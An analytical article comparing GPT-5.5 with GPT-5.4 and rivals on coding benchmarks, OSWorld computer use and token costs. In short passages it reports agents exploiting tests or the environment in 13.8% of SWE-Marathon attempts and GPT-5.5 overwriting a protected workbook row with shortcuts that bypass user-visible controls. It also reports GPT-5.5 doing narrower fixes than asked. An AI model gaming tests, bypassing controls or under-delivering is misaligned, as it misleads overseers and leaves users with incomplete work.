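Some companies test models by having them redo past changes to the companies' own software. For *GPT-5.5 is out, and it's the new quality-per-dollar leader*, Superconductor chose past changes to its Ruby on Rails application that it considered exemplary and gave the same jobs to every coding agent it supports. It ran GPT-5.5 at medium, high and xhigh effort and GPT-5.4 at high. Because the code is private, the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, and the work is closer to most programmers' jobs than fixing a bug in a famous library. But the test covers a single codebase, and its headline result combines quality with price. Superconductor also offers GPT-5.5 to its customers.

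OpenAI's announcement includes a few direct comparisons from people with early access. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, had spent days on a fault in a newly launched app before one of his best engineers rewrote part of the app. He later gave the broken version to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to see whether they would arrive at the same kind of rewrite, and only GPT-5.5 did. Pietro Schirano of the design company MagicPath had GPT-5.5 combine two versions of a project that differed by hundreds of changes, which it did in about 20 minutes.

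Shipper's trial is more informative than most praise from testers, because he knew what a good answer looked like and gave both models the same problem. But he tested them on only one problem, and OpenAI chose which stories to publish.

### Why the gains differ so much

Measured by the fall in failures, GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4 was about fifteen times as large on DeepSWE as on SWE-Bench Pro:

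| Test | Tester | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Gain in points | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | 57.7% | 58.6% | 0.9 | 2% |
| SWE-bench | Vals AI | 78.8% or less | 82.6% | 3.8 or more | 18% or more |
| Expert-SWE | OpenAI | 68.5% | 73.1% | 4.6 | 15% |
| DeepSWE | Datacurve | 56% | 70% | 14 | 32% |

The length of the work probably explains part of the difference. A long change gives a model more chances to forget a requirement or lose track of something it has read, and GPT-5.5 seems to do both less often. Datacurve found that GPT-5.5 missed stated requirements less than any other model in its comparison. OpenAI also tested how well the models find the right one of eight similar items hidden in a long text. On texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%, up from 57.5% for GPT-5.4. On texts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, it scored 83.1%, slightly below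 GPT-5.4's 86.0%. Better recall would therefore help with large codebases and long runs but do little for a short repair.

Task length can't be the only reason the gains differ, because GPT-5.5 gained more on SWE-bench than on SWE-Bench Pro, even though SWE-bench has the shortest tasks of the four tests.

SWE-Bench Pro's instructions may also discourage agents from testing their work. They tell the model not to modify the tests, and many agents respond by not writing any of their own. GPT-5.4 wrote and ran new tests in only 18% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs that Datacurve reviewed, compared with more than 80% on DeepSWE. If GPT-5.5 is better at checking its own work, its SWE-Bench Pro score would reflect little of that improvement.

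The harness may have inflated the gain on DeepSWE. OpenAI trains its models to edit files with a particular tool, but mini-SWE-agent makes them use ordinary shell commands. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4's score fell far more than GPT-5.5's when testers moved the models from Codex CLI to a plain harness. If the same happened on DeepSWE, part of the 14-point gain comes from GPT-5.5 coping better with an unfamiliar harness. Someone who upgrades within the Codex agent would probably see a smaller gain.

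Changing the effort setting can shift a score by an amount similar to the gain from a new model, enough to hide that gain or create an apparent one. On the first version of DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 scored eight points higher at xhigh effort than at high, which is more than half its lead over GPT-5.4. A programmer who switches to GPT-5.5 and lowers the effort to save money could lose much of the benefit.

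### Scores of later models

Newer models score slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 scored 67% on version 1.1, while LLM Reference lists several results from September to November 2026 at about 74%, with GPT-6 Astra at xhigh effort just below them. GPT-5.5 ranks nineteenth in Vals AI's SWE-bench table, which Vals AI has archived.

Some newer tests also grade code quality. In Senior SWE-Bench, the basic score measures only whether a change works, while the "tasteful" score also penalises bloated code and code that doesn't follow a project's usual practices. In July, Snorkel AI (2026) listed GPT-5.5 last of five models on the tasteful score, behind Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5 had the highest basic score, 62.1% on a single attempt.

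Very long projects remain hard for agents. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks, and agents process an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt. When it came out in June, the leading agents completed fewer than 30% of the tasks, and agents tried to exploit the tests or the environment in 13.8% of attempts.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine leading models in November on another feature of real work, having to build on earlier decisions. Each of the 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 requests. After the first request, the agent starts each one from the code it has already written, so an awkward design in the second step can make the ninth much harder. The best model solved 18.5% of the tasks, and every model failed the same 38.

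## How well does GPT-5.5 operate a computer?

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 completed 78.7% of OSWorld-Verified, a set of short desktop tasks that an agent does by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. GPT-5.4 completed 75.0%, a difference small enough that chance could explain it. Most of OpenAI's recent progress on this test came with GPT-5.3-Codex. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer set of tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, GPT-5.5 completed 13%.

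### Two ways to operate software

Computer use follows the same kind of loop as agentic coding, but the model works mainly from screenshots. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model returns an action, such as a click 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top. The harness performs the action, takes a new screenshot and sends that to the model. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or impossible, or after a maximum number of steps.

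Clicking in the right place is a large part of the difficulty. The model has to recognise the right button and produce its coordinates, and a click a few pixels too low can select the wrong menu item.

An agent can often avoid the mouse by writing code. To fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet, it can run a short Python script that edits the file directly instead of clicking and typing in each cell. On websites, a library called Playwright lets a program find a button in the page's code and press it, so the model doesn't have to work out where on the screen to click. Scripts are fast and exact when the data is in a file or page that a program can read. They help less when the result depends on how something looks, or when they can't easily control the application.

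OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on two browser tasks benchmarks. On WebArena-Verified, using screenshots and the page's code, it scored 67.3%, compared with 65.4% for GPT-5.2. On Online-Mind2Web, using only screenshots, it scored 92.8%, compared with 70.9% for the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. The announcement of GPT-5.5 includes neither test. OpenAI called the new model's gains "especially strong" in computer use, but the only score it gave for operating a computer was on OSWorld-Verified.

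### How OSWorld checks a task

*OSWorld*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, describes 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a free operating system. The tasks use ordinary programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP, and 101 of them involve more than one program. Each attempt runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers can reset afterwards. Thirty tasks are impossible, for example because the program lacks the feature the user wants, and the agent passes those by reporting that they can't be done. In the original 2024 tests, the best model completed 12.2% of the tasks.

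In one task, the agent has to rename "Sheet 1" of a workbook to "LARS Resources", place a copy of it before "Sheet 2", and give the copy the same name with "(Backup)" at the end. A sensible agent would right-click the sheet's tab, choose the rename command, type the new name and press Enter. It would then open the menu again, choose the copy command, and set the position and name in the window that appears. It needs a new screenshot after most of these actions, because it has to see where a menu or window has opened before clicking on it.

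When the agent stops, the benchmark's software retrieves the finished workbook from the virtual machine and downloads a correct version. A checking function then compares the sheet names and data in the two workbooks. As on Terminal-Bench, the method doesn't matter, so an agent that used a script would also pass.

Checks like this are hard to write well, because users can phrase a request loosely and agents can satisfy it in unexpected ways. XLANG Lab, the research group that maintains the benchmark, released a corrected edition in July 2025. According to its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. Some tasks had broken because websites had changed. One relied on a download option that speedtest.net had removed, and other sites had begun to block automated visitors.

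Other checks had rejected good work. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and an agent could reasonably change the blank line between them or leave it alone. Another task, changing the background of the code editor VS Code, was marked impossible, although an extension could do it.

XLANG Lab said it had mostly changed the checks and left the instructions alone, to keep scores comparable. Epoch AI reviewed every task and found that the update had also changed most of the instructions, and that the maintainers had since changed another 10%. Scores from different months may therefore come from slightly different tests.

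### Most of the improvement came before GPT-5.5

OpenAI's published scores on OSWorld-Verified run as follows, with Claude Opus 4.7 and the human result for comparison:

| Model | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47.3% | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 74.0% | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | – |
| People (original OSWorld) | 72.4% | – |

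The 74.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex comes from OpenAI's March announcement and replaces the 64.7% it had reported in February. In a footnote, OpenAI attributed the higher score to a new setting that keeps screenshots at their original resolution.

Lowering a screenshot's resolution makes it harder for a model to click accurately. If software halves the screenshot's width and height before the model receives it, a checkbox 16 pixels wide shrinks to 8. A model that misjudges the centre of the box by five pixels in the smaller picture will click ten pixels away on the real screen and miss, because the edge is only eight pixels from the centre. Small text also becomes harder to read. In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4V with shrunken screenshots on a tenth of the tasks and found that it did better at higher resolutions.

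The new setting raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score by 9.3 points, or about 34 tasks, without any change to the model. That is two and a half times the gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, so a developer whose harness shrinks screenshots could lose more points than the newer model adds.

GPT-5.3-Codex leads GPT-5.2 by about 27 points in both the original and the revised scores, so sharper screenshots don't explain the gap. OpenAI also raised GPT-5.2's score between the two announcements, from 37.9% to 47.3%. Better images are a likely cause, though the footnote doesn't mention that change.

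The jump also happened within the Codex line. GPT-5.2-Codex had scored 38.2%, almost the same as GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.3-Codex came out only seven weeks later. OpenAI hasn't explained what changed in training. It introduced GPT-5.4 as its first general-purpose model with built-in computer use, but GPT-5.4 scored only one point higher than GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model it replaced. Of the 31.4 points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, 85% came with GPT-5.3-Codex and 12% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI seems to have first developed this ability in a coding model and then carried it over to its general models.

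### A gain of 13 tasks

Testers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, according to the benchmark's website, *OSWorld*. On the remaining 361, GPT-5.5's gain of 3.7 points equals about 13 tasks, and its lead over Opus 4.7 equals two or three.

With 361 tasks, each model's score has a standard error of a little over 2 points, so a gap between two models would have to be about 6 points to be statistically significant.

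As with Terminal-Bench, that threshold is somewhat too strict, because both models attempted the same tasks. A better calculation counts only the tasks on which their results differed. Let b be the number that GPT-5.5 passed and GPT-5.4 failed, and c the number that GPT-5.4 passed and GPT-5.5 failed. The net gain, b − c, is 13. If the two models were equally good, b − c would have a standard error of √(b + c), so a gain of 13 is significant only if b + c is below 44, meaning that the models got the same result on at least 88% of the tasks. OpenAI hasn't published results for individual tasks, so outsiders can't check whether they did.

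Scores also vary between runs of the same agent. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the maintainers' official results from 7 August 2026, includes an agent built on GPT-5 whose scores over ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 vary as much and OpenAI ran each once, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A gap of 3.7 points would then be fairly unusual by chance, but not rare enough to rule chance out. GPT-5.5 is probably a little better than GPT-5.4 at these tasks.

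The maintainers run agents themselves for the official results, or check the records of trusted institutions. Yutori's copy has no entry for any of the four OpenAI models in the table above, so those scores come from OpenAI's own tests. Scores also depend heavily on test conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% when the maintainers allowed it 15 steps per task and 62.9% when they allowed 100. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 doesn't give a step limit.

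GPT-5.5 may not have been the best model on this test even at its release. The official results include a score of 80.4% for Holo3, which H Company trained specifically for computer use, and that score is dated three days before GPT-5.5 came out. It averages two runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the two models may be equally good. Holo3's result still suggests that specialised models could compete in computer use after OpenAI had given up its separate coding line. Another company, Pointer, built an agent around Opus 4.7 that could also run code, and it scored 83.6%. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% without such additions, and the best agent of any kind had reached 90.2%.

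OpenAI had attributed GPT-5.4's better computer use partly to better vision, citing MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images. GPT-5.4 scored 81.2% without tools, up from 79.5% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 also scored 81.2%. Answering questions about a chart is different from finding a button on a screen, but the score is no evidence that GPT-5.5's small gain in computer use came from better vision.

### What does beating the human score mean?

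GPT-5.5 scored six points higher than people on OSWorld-Verified, and GPT-5.3-Codex had already passed them once it had sharper screenshots. The human score comes from Xie and colleagues, who gave the tasks to computer science students with basic computer skills who had never used the software. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks correctly. Their median time was 112 seconds, although many tasks took them 15 minutes or more. Under the same conditions, they correctly completed 88% of 100 browser tasks from another benchmark. Someone who edits images in GIMP every day would presumably do better than a student opening it for the first time.

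The students took the original OSWorld, which had unclear instructions and faulty checks, and XLANG Lab reused their score for the corrected edition without testing people again. Some of the corrections would probably have raised the students' score too.

Even a fair comparison would cover only small pieces of office work. Epoch AI cites a count in which the median task needed six steps, where a step is a click, a keyboard command or a text entry. One six-step task is to fill the background layer of an open image with green. Only about 12% of tasks need more than 20 steps. An office worker also has to decide what needs doing, collect information from several people, remember it for hours and notice inconsistencies. A high score on OSWorld-Verified is good evidence that a model can carry out a clear, short request, but weak evidence that it could do an office worker's job.

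### How much of the score comes from using the screen?

Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal, the window for typing commands. In another 30% or so, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. Some models do this even when their harness gives them no tool for running code. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, installed Python spreadsheet packages and used them for a task that a person would do in the spreadsheet program.

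Xie and colleagues intended the benchmark to cover command-line work as well as windows and menus, and Epoch AI considers the terminal tasks appropriate for a broad test of computer use. But the scores are hard to interpret, because a model can improve by getting better at scripting rather than at using the screen. GPT-5.3-Codex gained 13 points on Terminal-Bench over its predecessor, so better scripting may have contributed to its 27-point gain on OSWorld-Verified. The terminal-only tasks are too few to account for that gain by themselves, but they could account for it together with the tasks where scripts replace much of the clicking.

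Epoch AI also judged that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors, nearly three times the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. In one task, the stored answer to a calculation is wrong. In another, the user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big, and the check accepts any amount of zooming out, even to an unreadable 10%. About another 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, which can change at any time.

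Many other instructions are ambiguous without being wrong. One asks the agent to align a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was clear enough. A model that uses the software well can still fail such a task by guessing the wrong meaning.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 recorded failures on OSWorld-Verified and found that ten (17.5%) were not the agent's fault. In eight, the agent had found a valid solution that the check rejected. In the other two, the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery. Two AI models, one of them GPT-5.5, judged all 150 attempts in the wider audit, and people reviewed every case where the models disagreed and a sample of the rest.

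If checks rejected GPT-5.5's work at the same rate, its score should have been about 82%. But 57 failures is a small sample, and the audit covered only failures, so it couldn't detect attempts that passed when they should have failed.

### GPT-5.5 on longer jobs

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) calls the tasks in the first version "short and narrow". The new version has 108 longer tasks and uses 31 websites that the researchers host themselves, which avoids failures caused by changes to live sites.

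One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, fill in an old-fashioned web form, find the right amounts among receipts, emails and bank records, and look up the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The agent should also ask the user about an inconsistency in the evidence.

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint an agent satisfies, while the completion rate counts only tasks where it satisfies all of them. Epoch AI charts the completion rate. The difference matters because a company can't pay an expense claim that has the wrong account code, even if every other field is correct.

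XLANG Lab tested GPT-5.5 itself, which makes this the most useful independent evidence on the model's computer use. These are the results for models that could take several actions per step, at the highest effort and with up to 500 steps:

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had nearly equal partial scores, as they had on the older test. Opus 4.7 completed about six more tasks, but with only 108 tasks that difference isn't statistically significant. The researchers didn't test GPT-5.4, so it's unclear from these results whether GPT-5.5 improved on it. The results do show that a success rate of nearly 80% on two-minute tasks is a poor guide to performance on tasks that take an hour or more.

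GPT-5.5 completed about the same share of tasks whether it was limited to 150, 300 or 500 steps. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both did worse on longer tasks. They completed 20% to 24% of tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that would take more than 163 minutes.

GPT-5.5 also put 78% of its effort into code, files and direct connections to software, while Opus 4.7 put 37% into those methods and 37% into using the screen. With this approach, GPT-5.5 often made some progress. It scored zero on 19% of tasks, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7, and did better on tasks that need precise layout or geometry. These figures come from one run per model, so they don't prove that GPT-5.5's approach caused its results.

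The approach failed when the user needed a file that worked normally in its own program. In a task about purchase orders, GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one of the approvals. In a presentation task that called for a Morph transition, which animates objects on one slide changing into those on the next, GPT-5.5 produced a series of rendered pictures instead. Some of its other shortcuts bypassed the controls a user would see, which may be a safety problem as well as a quality problem.

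Some failures come from the screenshot loop. In a travel-booking task, an advertisement moves around the page while the agent chooses its next action. The agent can see the close button and aim at it correctly, but the button has moved by the time the harness clicks. A person closes the same advertisement easily.

### OSWorld 2.0 since GPT-5.5

In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 75 minutes per task, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes. These scores include partial credit, so GPT-6 Astra may have completed fewer than 72.6% of the tasks. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort has a partial score of 77.67% but a completion rate of only 44.33%. OpenAI didn't report a completion rate for either of its models.

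The new scores also can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 49.5%, because OpenAI used an August version of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access, while XLANG Lab had run GPT-5.5 on the full June set. The times come from simulations of how quickly the models respond.

In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-6 Astra took 47% less time than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 6.9 points higher. It was also much better at locating targets in crowded, high-resolution screenshots of professional software, scoring 92.7% on the ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

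## Does GPT-5.5 use fewer tokens, and does it cost less?

GPT-5.5 usually writes fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 for the same work, but OpenAI charges twice as much per token, so it generally costs more at the same effort setting. Outside estimates of the increase range from 6% to 92%, largely because they measure different things. Customers can save money by lowering the effort setting. In one set of tests, GPT-5.5 at medium effort matched GPT-5.4's score at xhigh for less than half the cost.

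### OpenAI's claim and its prices

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 uses "significantly fewer tokens to complete the same Codex tasks" than GPT-5.4. The announcement doesn't give a percentage, list the tasks, or specify whether the claim covers only output tokens, which the model writes, or also the tokens it reads. Later in the announcement, OpenAI says more cautiously that it tuned the Codex agent so that GPT-5.5 gives better results with fewer tokens "for most users". OpenAI also said GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 while using fewer tokens on Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro and its private Expert-SWE test.

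OpenAI gives a 90% discount on cached input, which is text its servers have already processed for an earlier request, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). That makes the two price lists as follows:

| Price per million tokens | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Cached input | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| Output | $15.00 | $30.00 |

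Since all three prices doubled, a customer with the same mix of tokens pays the same total only if GPT-5.5 uses half as many. Prompts of more than 272,000 input tokens also carry a surcharge, according to a guide by the company Verdent that cites OpenAI's documentation. The surcharge doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole session.

*The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that customers care more about the cost of a finished job than the price of a token, so an expensive model can be good value if it solves a problem with fewer tokens. Three sets of outside figures help test whether GPT-5.5 uses fewer tokens to solve a problem.

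### Ten benchmarks at xhigh effort

Artificial Analysis had access to GPT-5.5 before its release and ran it on the Intelligence Index, the same ten benchmarks it had used to test GPT-5.4. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that at xhigh effort, GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer output tokens than GPT-5.4, but the whole run cost about 20% more. The price per token was twice as high, so 0.6 times as many tokens cost 1.2 times as much.

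That calculation works only if output makes up nearly all of the bill, or if input falls by a similar share. It is a good approximation for a hard science question. Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens and GPT-5.4 generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. The prompt costs a quarter of a cent and the output costs 30 cents. If GPT-5.5 generates 40% fewer tokens, the total rises by 21%, from about 30 cents to 36.5 cents. A coding agent reads far more than it writes, so the same reduction in output cuts its bill by a much smaller percentage.

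The effort setting changes the cost more than the choice between the two models does. GPT-5.5 cost about $500 to run on the index at low effort and $1,200 at medium. At xhigh it cost roughly $3,400, 30% less than Claude Opus 4.7's $4,800.

The $1,200 result is the best evidence that GPT-5.5 can save money. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 scored the same as Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. Before GPT-5.5 came out, Opus 4.7 was level with OpenAI's best model, and GPT-5.4 at xhigh cost $2,950 to run. So a customer satisfied with GPT-5.4's results at xhigh could apparently get similar ones from GPT-5.5 for about 60% less. The customer would have to switch to medium effort, though, and the saving might not hold for programming, which is a small part of the index.

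### What OpenRouter's customers paid

OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models and keeps records of the requests. *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026) looked at customers who had used GPT-5.4 more than any other model and then made GPT-5.5 their main model. It compared their requests from 21 to 23 April with those from 25 to 28 April, leaving out cancelled requests and any with images, files, audio or video. Token counts for the two models are comparable because both use the same family of tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens.

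| Prompt size in tokens | Median reply, GPT-5.4 | Median reply, GPT-5.5 | Change in reply length | Change in cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 121 | 129 | +7% | +92% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | 140 | 213 | +52% | +69% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 211 | 143 | −32% | +51% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | 185 | 150 | −19% | +62% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | 188 | 136 | −28% | +49% |
| Over 128,000 | 215 | 143 | −34% | +85% |

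Replies to prompts of more than 10,000 tokens became shorter, and most steps of a coding agent's run would fall in that range. Replies to prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens became much longer. Cost rose in every group, by 49% to 92%.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* compares this with the 20% increase on the Intelligence Index and says the results differ because benchmarks aren't real tasks. That may be part of the reason, but the two studies also measure different things. Summerville divided what customers paid by the number of tokens. If GPT-5.5 finished a repair in 20 requests and GPT-5.4 needed 30, the customer would pay for fewer requests, but the cost per million tokens might hardly change. It also wouldn't reflect the added expense if GPT-5.5 needed more requests.

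Shorter replies, which Summerville credits with limiting the increase, can't be the whole explanation. In the group with prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, every price doubled and the median reply grew by half, which should have more than doubled the cost per million tokens, but it rose by only 69%. Shorter replies also save little on long prompts. An 80,000-token request to GPT-5.4 cost about six cents at the average rate for its group, and a median reply of 188 tokens accounts for less than a third of a cent of that.

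Something else must have changed between the two periods. The average reply length may have changed differently from the median, and a few very long replies can make up much of a bill. Customers may also have sent more text that was already in the cache. The earlier period was Tuesday to Thursday and the later one Saturday to Tuesday, so customers may have been doing different work.

The post doesn't give the number of customers or requests, and people who switch within days of a release may not be typical. Still, the figures come from customers' actual bills, and they show a clear rise in the price of processing a given amount of text, but not how much more it cost to finish a job.

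### Whole coding tasks

The Coding Agent Index does measure whole tasks, and it tests the OpenAI models in the Codex agent. Amplifying's *OpenAI Codex*, a page from a site that tracks coding agents, reproduces its figures from 9 June 2026. They are averages over 358 tasks, with three attempts at each:

| Model and effort in the Codex agent | Total tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
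|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium | 2.5 million | $2.09 | 7 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 2.8 million | $2.21 | 7 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 4.8 million | $4.33 | 9 minutes |

At medium effort, GPT-5.5 used 12% more total tokens than GPT-5.4 and cost 6% more. This result contradicts OpenAI's claim about Codex tasks if the claim refers to total tokens. The claim could still be true of output tokens, which Amplifying doesn't list separately.

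Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, confirms only part of this. Its article *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (20 May 2026) reports that rival agents at medium effort cost between $1.24 and $2.21 per task. The top of that range matches Amplifying's figure for GPT-5.5, but the article doesn't identify the agent. It gives neither GPT-5.4's cost nor any token totals.

The same article puts GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort at $4.82 per task, 11% more than Amplifying's $4.33. Both figures probably come from the same tests, because the scores match and Amplifying's 358 tasks are more than the June version of the index contained. Neither source explains the discrepancy, which is larger than the 6% difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The two models may therefore have cost about the same at medium effort, or GPT-5.5 may have cost noticeably more.

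The cost rose surprisingly little. With the same mix of tokens, doubled prices and 12% more tokens would have raised it from $2.09 to about $4.68, so GPT-5.5 must have used a much larger share of cheap tokens. Less output could explain some of this, but probably not all. If both models read about 80,000 tokens of new input per task, output would have had to fall from roughly 87,000 tokens to 15,000 to explain all of it, an 83% drop compared with the 40% drop on the Intelligence Index.

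The most likely remaining cause is caching. *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*, a summer version of Artificial Analysis' index page, warns that the share of input served from the cache depends on how a provider routes requests, and that this can change the cost considerably. If successive requests reach different servers, the second server may not have the earlier text stored. In November, Artificial Analysis began using each model's typical cache rate instead of the rate observed during a test. The June figures predate that change, so GPT-5.5's runs may by chance have had more of their input served from the cache.

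GPT-5.5 also completed more of the work, scoring 60.4 to GPT-5.4's 53.6. If those scores are treated as success rates, the cost per successful task fell from $3.90 to $3.66. This estimate is rough because one part of the index gave partial credit at the time, but it suggests that a customer who discards failed attempts might have paid slightly less for each success with GPT-5.5.

A customer who moved from GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort to GPT-5.5 at xhigh would have paid about twice as much per task. According to Verdent, medium is the default in OpenAI's API, so customers who never changed the setting would have avoided that increase.

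### Cheaper competitors in coding

OpenAI also said in its announcement that GPT-5.5 achieved leading results on Artificial Analysis's Coding Index at half the cost of competing models. That is a different test from the Coding Agent Index. In May's results for whole coding tasks, Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting cost $4.10 per task in Anthropic's harness, while GPT-5.5 at xhigh cost $4.82. Their scores were within a point of each other, so GPT-5.5 no longer had a cost advantage over Opus.

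Composer 2.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor, was far cheaper than either, at seven cents per task. Cursor made it by giving Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, a lot of additional training. It scored 62 on the index, three points below GPT-5.5 at xhigh and slightly above GPT-5.5 at medium. OpenAI's decision to stop making a separate coding model therefore left room for others to compete on price. This doesn't prove that specialised models are cheaper to run, because prices also reflect what a company chooses to charge.

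### One coding task on both price lists

An agent's total tokens far exceed its output because the harness resends the conversation at every step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but not GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, as they fixed bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Input made up most of the cost even with caching. A closer analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that cached input was the largest expense in every phase, from planning to final checks, although each cached token was very cheap.

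This illustration applies OpenAI's real prices to the earlier made-up 50-step run, which starts with 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 at each step. Suppose GPT-5.4 writes 400 of those 2,000 tokens and the harness adds the rest. Over the whole run, the model reads 2.95 million tokens, of which 108,000 are new and the others come from the cache. It writes 20,000 tokens.

| Illustrative run | Cached input | New input | Output | Total |
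|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 50 steps | $0.71 | $0.27 | $0.30 | $1.28 |
| GPT-5.5, same tokens | $1.42 | $0.54 | $0.60 | $2.56 |
| GPT-5.5, 40% less output | $1.33 | $0.50 | $0.36 | $2.19 |
| GPT-5.5, 40% less output and 34 steps | $0.65 | $0.35 | $0.24 | $1.25 |

If GPT-5.5 produces 40% less output, it still costs 71% more than GPT-5.4 here, compared with 21% more for the science question. Taking fewer steps saves much more, because the agent rereads the whole conversation at each step. GPT-5.5 becomes cheaper than GPT-5.4 if it finishes in 34 steps instead of 50.

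Caching affects cost even more. Without it, the GPT-5.4 run would cost $7.68, six times as much. So two cost measurements of the same model can differ if one run had better access to the cache.

With the same tokens and the same discount on cached input, the run would cost about $0.97 on GPT-5.3-Codex. A programmer who had stayed with that model would therefore need GPT-5.5 to save more steps to break even.

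### Testing the cost on one's own work

A developer can't find out which model uses fewer tokens or costs less by running each model once on a single bug. Bai and colleagues ran every model four times on each of 500 tasks. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. With typical variation between runs, a developer would need roughly 70 tasks to tell a 12% difference in token use from chance.

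It is also hard to predict which tasks will use the most tokens. Experts had estimated how long each bug would take a person to fix, but their estimates only weakly predicted token use. About 7% of the bugs rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour. The models were little better at predicting their own token use. Their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were consistently too low.

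Using more tokens didn't reliably produce better work. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. A model that avoids this repetition can use fewer tokens without doing worse work, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 already repeated themselves less than most of the other models.

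A model can also save tokens by doing less than it should. Kan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 for several weeks before its release, and one of their engineers found it too cautious about changing code. The engineer thought this caution saved tokens but made the work less correct, and came to treat the words "narrow fix" in a reply as a reason to recheck it. If the user has to ask for the rest of the repair, the second request uses some or all of the tokens saved. This is only one engineer's impression, and most of the firm's engineers had begun using the Codex agent alongside Claude. Still, a token count is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model finished the job.

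The dollar figures apply to people who pay by the token. Many programmers use the Codex agent through a ChatGPT subscription with a usage allowance, and they reach its limit sooner on tasks that would cost more by the token.

### Speed per token and time per task

OpenAI said GPT-5.5 matches GPT-5.4's per-token latency, the time it takes to produce each token. The time for a task also depends on how many tokens the model writes, how long it spends reading, and how long the agent waits for tests and other programs. At 80 tokens a second, the 20,000 output tokens in the illustration take a little over four minutes, and 12,000 take two and a half.

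Artificial Analysis measured GPT-5.5 at 77 tokens a second at medium effort and 86 at xhigh. But the first token of the answer took under 6 seconds to arrive at medium and 39 seconds at xhigh, because the model generates much more reasoning before it answers at the higher setting.

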